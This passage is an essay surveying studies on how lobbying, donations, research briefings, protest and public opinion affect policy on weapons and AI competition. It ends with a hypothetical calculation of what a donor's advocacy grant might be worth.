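The advocates also supply much of the history, as Matthew Meselson did on germ weapons and the physicists who went to Kazakhstan did on nuclear tests. They can exaggerate their influence without being dishonest, because an adviser knows what he recommended and what the president decided but rarely sees the other advice the president received. Officials also have reasons to be polite about advice they did not need.

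Even a neutral historian, such as Benjamin Soskis, who wrote about the Nunn-Lugar Act, cannot observe what would have happened in November 1991 without Ashton Carter's briefing. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluators had no comparison group for its grants.

Histories are better at ruling out claims of influence, because dates can show that a policy came too early for a campaign to have caused it. This was the case with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But to estimate how often advocacy works, researchers need either many cases, including failures, or random assignment, which makes the officials who hear a message similar on average to those who do not.

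### The advantage of existing policy

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied a random sample of 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, so that they would not look only at famous victories. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides who had worked on the issues between 1999 and 2002, went through 20,000 lobbying reports and followed each issue for four years, according to UNC Endeavors, his university's magazine.

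About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in success. One reason is that rich organisations often oppose each other. Another is that existing law already reflects past victories by the powerful, who then only have to defend it. Baumgartner told Pacific Standard that if the wealthy really wanted something, "they probably already have it". Large reforms followed a change of president far more often than a surge of lobbying money.

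Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that a few long-established groups can still get their way when total spending on the two sides of an issue cancels out.

Existing policy is hard to change, which helps advocates of restraint on some issues and hurts them on others. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so anyone who wants a test has to change existing policy. But the country has no federal law on AI safety, so the industry only needs to block one. In a race, unlike in most of the issues Baumgartner studied, weapons and AI systems keep improving while policy stays the same, so a campaign that only prevents a new decision may achieve nothing. The findings probably apply fairly well to open fights in Congress, such as those over AI law and chip exports, but they are a poor guide to secret decisions like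 Harry Truman's on the hydrogen bomb, which no lobbying report would have recorded.

### What a donation buys

Donors usually give to politicians who already agree with them, so a link between donations and votes is weak evidence that donations change votes. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment from the summer of 2013 that avoids this problem. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from the same party, asking them to meet supporters who wanted a chemical banned. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described them as donors, and the emails to the other 127 described them as constituents.

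A member of Congress or chief of staff met 12.5 per cent of the groups described as donors, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others. Donors and others were about equally likely to get a meeting of any kind, including with a junior aide (48 and 43 per cent). The difference in senior meetings is based on only eight meetings against three, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

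The experiment provides almost no evidence about effects on policy, because only nine legislators signed up to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, tested how American municipalities handled freedom of information requests and found no advantage for donors. The two results are compatible, because municipalities are legally required to answer such requests, whereas a congressman can choose whom to meet.

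If a few words in an email can get a dozen strangers a meeting with a chief of staff, a contractor that has donated for years can presumably get one easily. Meetings matter most on technical subjects, where legislators depend on whoever explains the issue first. The experiment is less relevant to decisions inside the White House or the Pentagon, where a security clearance may matter more than a donation. It also suggests that the money safety groups now spend on elections may at least gain them access, even when their candidate loses.

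### Giving leaders the evidence

The most encouraging experiment for researchers took place in Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. They phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they used such letters.

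Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 31.7 per cent sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to about 20 points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised the share by roughly 4 points. That is the better figure for a donor paying for the whole exercise.

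In a second experiment, 764 local officials could bid for the results of research on programmes for young children, using lottery tickets the researchers gave them. On average they offered the equivalent of about $36. About three quarters changed their estimates of the programmes' effects after seeing the findings. Officials gave more weight to larger studies, though not as much as statistical theory implies they should. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials discounted evidence because it contradicted what they already thought.

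The researchers also warn that they chose a cheap, simple policy with no obvious political opponents. A mayor could send the letters without anyone else's approval, and no official lost power as a result. A leader deciding on a weapon hears contrary advice from people she relies on, and there is no randomised trial of restraint among rival states to show her. Ten points is therefore close to an upper limit for the effect of a briefing on a dangerous technology. The result transfers best to technical details that no powerful body cares about, such as how to test an AI model or count the chips in a data centre.

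### Protest and arms talks

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf tested whether peace protest made the United States more willing to enter talks on strategic weapons during the Cold War. He used a statistical model that allowed for other influences and checked the result against case histories. He found that protest could push a reluctant government towards talks. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, was not instinctively inclined to halt nuclear testing, but protest at home and abroad led his administration to put testing at the top of its agenda.

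Knopf also found that protesters' influence faded once serious negotiations began. They had little effect on the terms, which seemed to be decided independently of the protests, but they could matter again when the Senate had to approve a treaty. The 1963 test ban, which still allowed underground testing, fits this pattern well.

The statistics cannot fully separate the effect of protest from the effect of the fear that causes it. People march when war seems likely, and a president may seek talks then for the same reason. There were also few decisions to enter arms talks during the Cold War, so a handful of episodes could change the result. Giugni, who studies social movements at the University of Geneva, is more sceptical about protest in general. In the journal *Mobilization*, he describes three common models, in which protest changes policy by itself, through political allies and public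 opinion, or only in combination with them. He leaves open the possibility that protest often has little effect in any of these ways.

Of the studies here, Knopf's covers the decisions most like those in a technology race, but the public knew about those decisions. There were no protest marches against the Soviet germ-weapons programme, which was secret, or against the American hydrogen bomb before Truman announced it.

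### Jobs, contractors and votes on weapons

The worked example at the start assumed that leaders give some weight to people who profit from competition. Studies of Congress suggest that they do, but that contractors' influence is easy to overestimate. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found that in the Senate's votes on missile defence from 1968 to 1970, a senator's ideology predicted his vote better than his party or the economic benefit to his state. James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in 1990 about votes on strategic nuclear weapons, which conservatives supported whether or not a local factory built them.

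Rebecca Thorpe's 2014 book on American military spending gives more importance to jobs. She found that legislators were more likely to support higher military budgets if they came from places whose economies depend heavily on defence work, often rural ones with few other large employers. The studies can be reconciled because local wages matter more directly in a vote on the size of the budget than in a vote on whether the country needs a missile, where senators have more reason to think about strategy.

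Research on political donations is even less conclusive. A review cited by Kalla and Broockman found that more than three quarters of the evidence was inconclusive or contradicted the idea that campaign money buys votes. They also cite work showing that companies give less to legislators who lose their seats on the committees that regulate those companies. The companies evidently expect something in return for their donations, most likely attention in committee, long before a final vote.

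Ideology also explains much about which treaties win support. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to find which combinations of conditions accompanied support or rejection. The strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, helped cause the decline of arms control after the Cold War. With only 24 cases, the method can't measure how much each factor contributed. Concessions can sometimes win sceptics over. Barack Obama got the New START treaty through the Senate by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons, a far larger concession than advocates could offer.

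These studies apply directly to weapons that Congress votes on. They are mildly discouraging for advocates, because a campaign can promise a town other jobs but cannot easily change what a senator believes about Russia or China.

### Does talk of a race change minds?

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons. Support rose to 53 per cent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup apparently put both questions to the same people, who could see which answer the second question suggested, so the rise may overstate how much another country's weapons programme changes opinion.

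Few large randomised studies have tested the race argument. The best known appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019. Americans in the experiment read different messages about AI competition with China. Most of the messages had little effect, but a warning about the dangers of an arms race reduced support for investing in military AI. Many respondents saw no conflict between outspending China and cooperating with it, so advocates may need to explain why a country cannot always do both.

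More recent surveys find that Americans want to lead in AI and also want rules. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025, and 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Yet when people chose who should run the most capable systems, partnerships between countries or between government and business were more popular than the US government alone. People who worried more about China were somewhat more likely to choose the government or private firms, but not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above", which suggests that many people have not yet formed an opinion.

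Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a poll of 2,702 voters in April 2026, found that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead. The industry's argument about China therefore seems to persuade voters less than it persuades legislators. However, voters rarely face the choice as plainly as the poll presented it, and an opponent's advertisement would describe it differently.

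*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 in seven countries, including the United States and China. People chose between invented sets of AI rules whose features varied at random, which let the researchers measure how much each feature affected their choices. Respondents generally preferred safety to innovation and international to national rules. International rules would need the agreement of the Chinese and US governments, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

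Experts are less willing to support international research projects unconditionally when the partners are Chinese. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, asked 1,249 current and former US officials, think-tank staff and scholars of international relations about funding an unclassified research project that had passed peer review. They found that 68 per cent supported it without conditions when the partners were German, compared with 28 per cent when they were Chinese. Most of the others asked about Chinese partners wanted safeguards, such as a guarantee that no partner had military ties, and only 13 per cent would have refused outright. A separate experiment with 7,154 scientists found a smaller gap, with 48 per cent support for German partners and 30 per cent for Chinese ones.

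Furnas and colleagues sampled people much closer to power than the respondents in an ordinary poll, but their experiment varied the country named and did not test arguments about a race. Respondents may have been thinking of espionage or human rights instead. The practical lesson for organisers of joint work on AI safety is to write the safeguards into the first proposal.

Talk of a race also affects people in China. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded a random group of Chinese internet users of the AI competition or of American sanctions. The reminders made them more willing to give personal data to private companies, probably out of nationalism. American threats may therefore help the Chinese firms that gain from competition.

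All this evidence concerns opinions people hold when no opponent is arguing back and no crisis is under way. It is most useful for predicting how voters will react to a bill. It is less useful for predicting how a president will respond to a secret report that a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system, because the president will decide without waiting for a poll.

### What a grant might be worth

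None of these studies estimates the chance that a particular grant will change a particular decision about a rival state, which is what a donor needs to know. A hypothetical example can at least show how much depends on that chance.

Suppose a donor considers spending $5 million on a campaign for a limit on a dangerous technology. If the campaign succeeds, the limit reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. If preventing the catastrophe for certain would be worth $10 trillion, success is worth $10 billion. The campaign might also make the race worse by the same amount, for example by convincing officials that the rival is close behind, or by making restraint the cause of one party. Let *p* be the chance that the campaign brings about the limit and *q* the chance that it does the harm. The net value of the grant is then

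(*p* − *q*) × $10 billion − $5 million.

| | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.5% | *q* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1% | +$5 million | −$45 million | −$195 million |
| *p* = 1% | +$95 million | +$45 million | −$105 million |
| *p* = 5% | +$495 million | +$445 million | +$295 million |

The cost of the grant hardly matters except in the top left corner. If the campaign carries no risk of harm, it is worth funding when its chance of success is above 1 in 2,000, which is why such grants look attractive to donors who consider only the benefits. A small chance of harm can mean the campaign is no longer worth funding.

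The table also favors the campaign, because it assumes the limit would never come without the campaign. Several decisions in the earlier cases would probably have come within a year or two anyway. If the benefit is spread evenly over ten years and the campaign only brings the limit forward by two, success is worth $2 billion. At *p* = 0.1% and *q* = 0, the grant then loses $3 million instead of gaining $5 million.

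The experiments help somewhat in estimating *p*. An invitation to a briefing made Brazilian mayors about 4 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that had no opponents. For a single grant aimed at a contested decision about a rival, 5 per cent therefore looks too high, and 0.1 to 1 per cent seems more reasonable. The experiments are almost no help in estimating *q*, because none was designed to measure whether advocacy makes a rivalry between states worse.

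Learning more about *q* before making the grant could be worth a lot. If *p* is 1 per cent and *q* averages 2 per cent, the grant loses $105 million on average. But that average could combine two equally likely possibilities: a harmless campaign with *q* = 0 and a dangerous one with *q* = 4 per cent. In that case, a perfectly reliable study costing $500,000 would let the donor fund the campaign only if it was harmless. She would have a 50 per cent chance of gaining $95 million and would otherwise not make the grant, for an average gain of $47 million after paying for the study. Real studies would be much less reliable. For example, a survey can show that a slogan alarms American voters, but not how a general in Beijing will interpret it.
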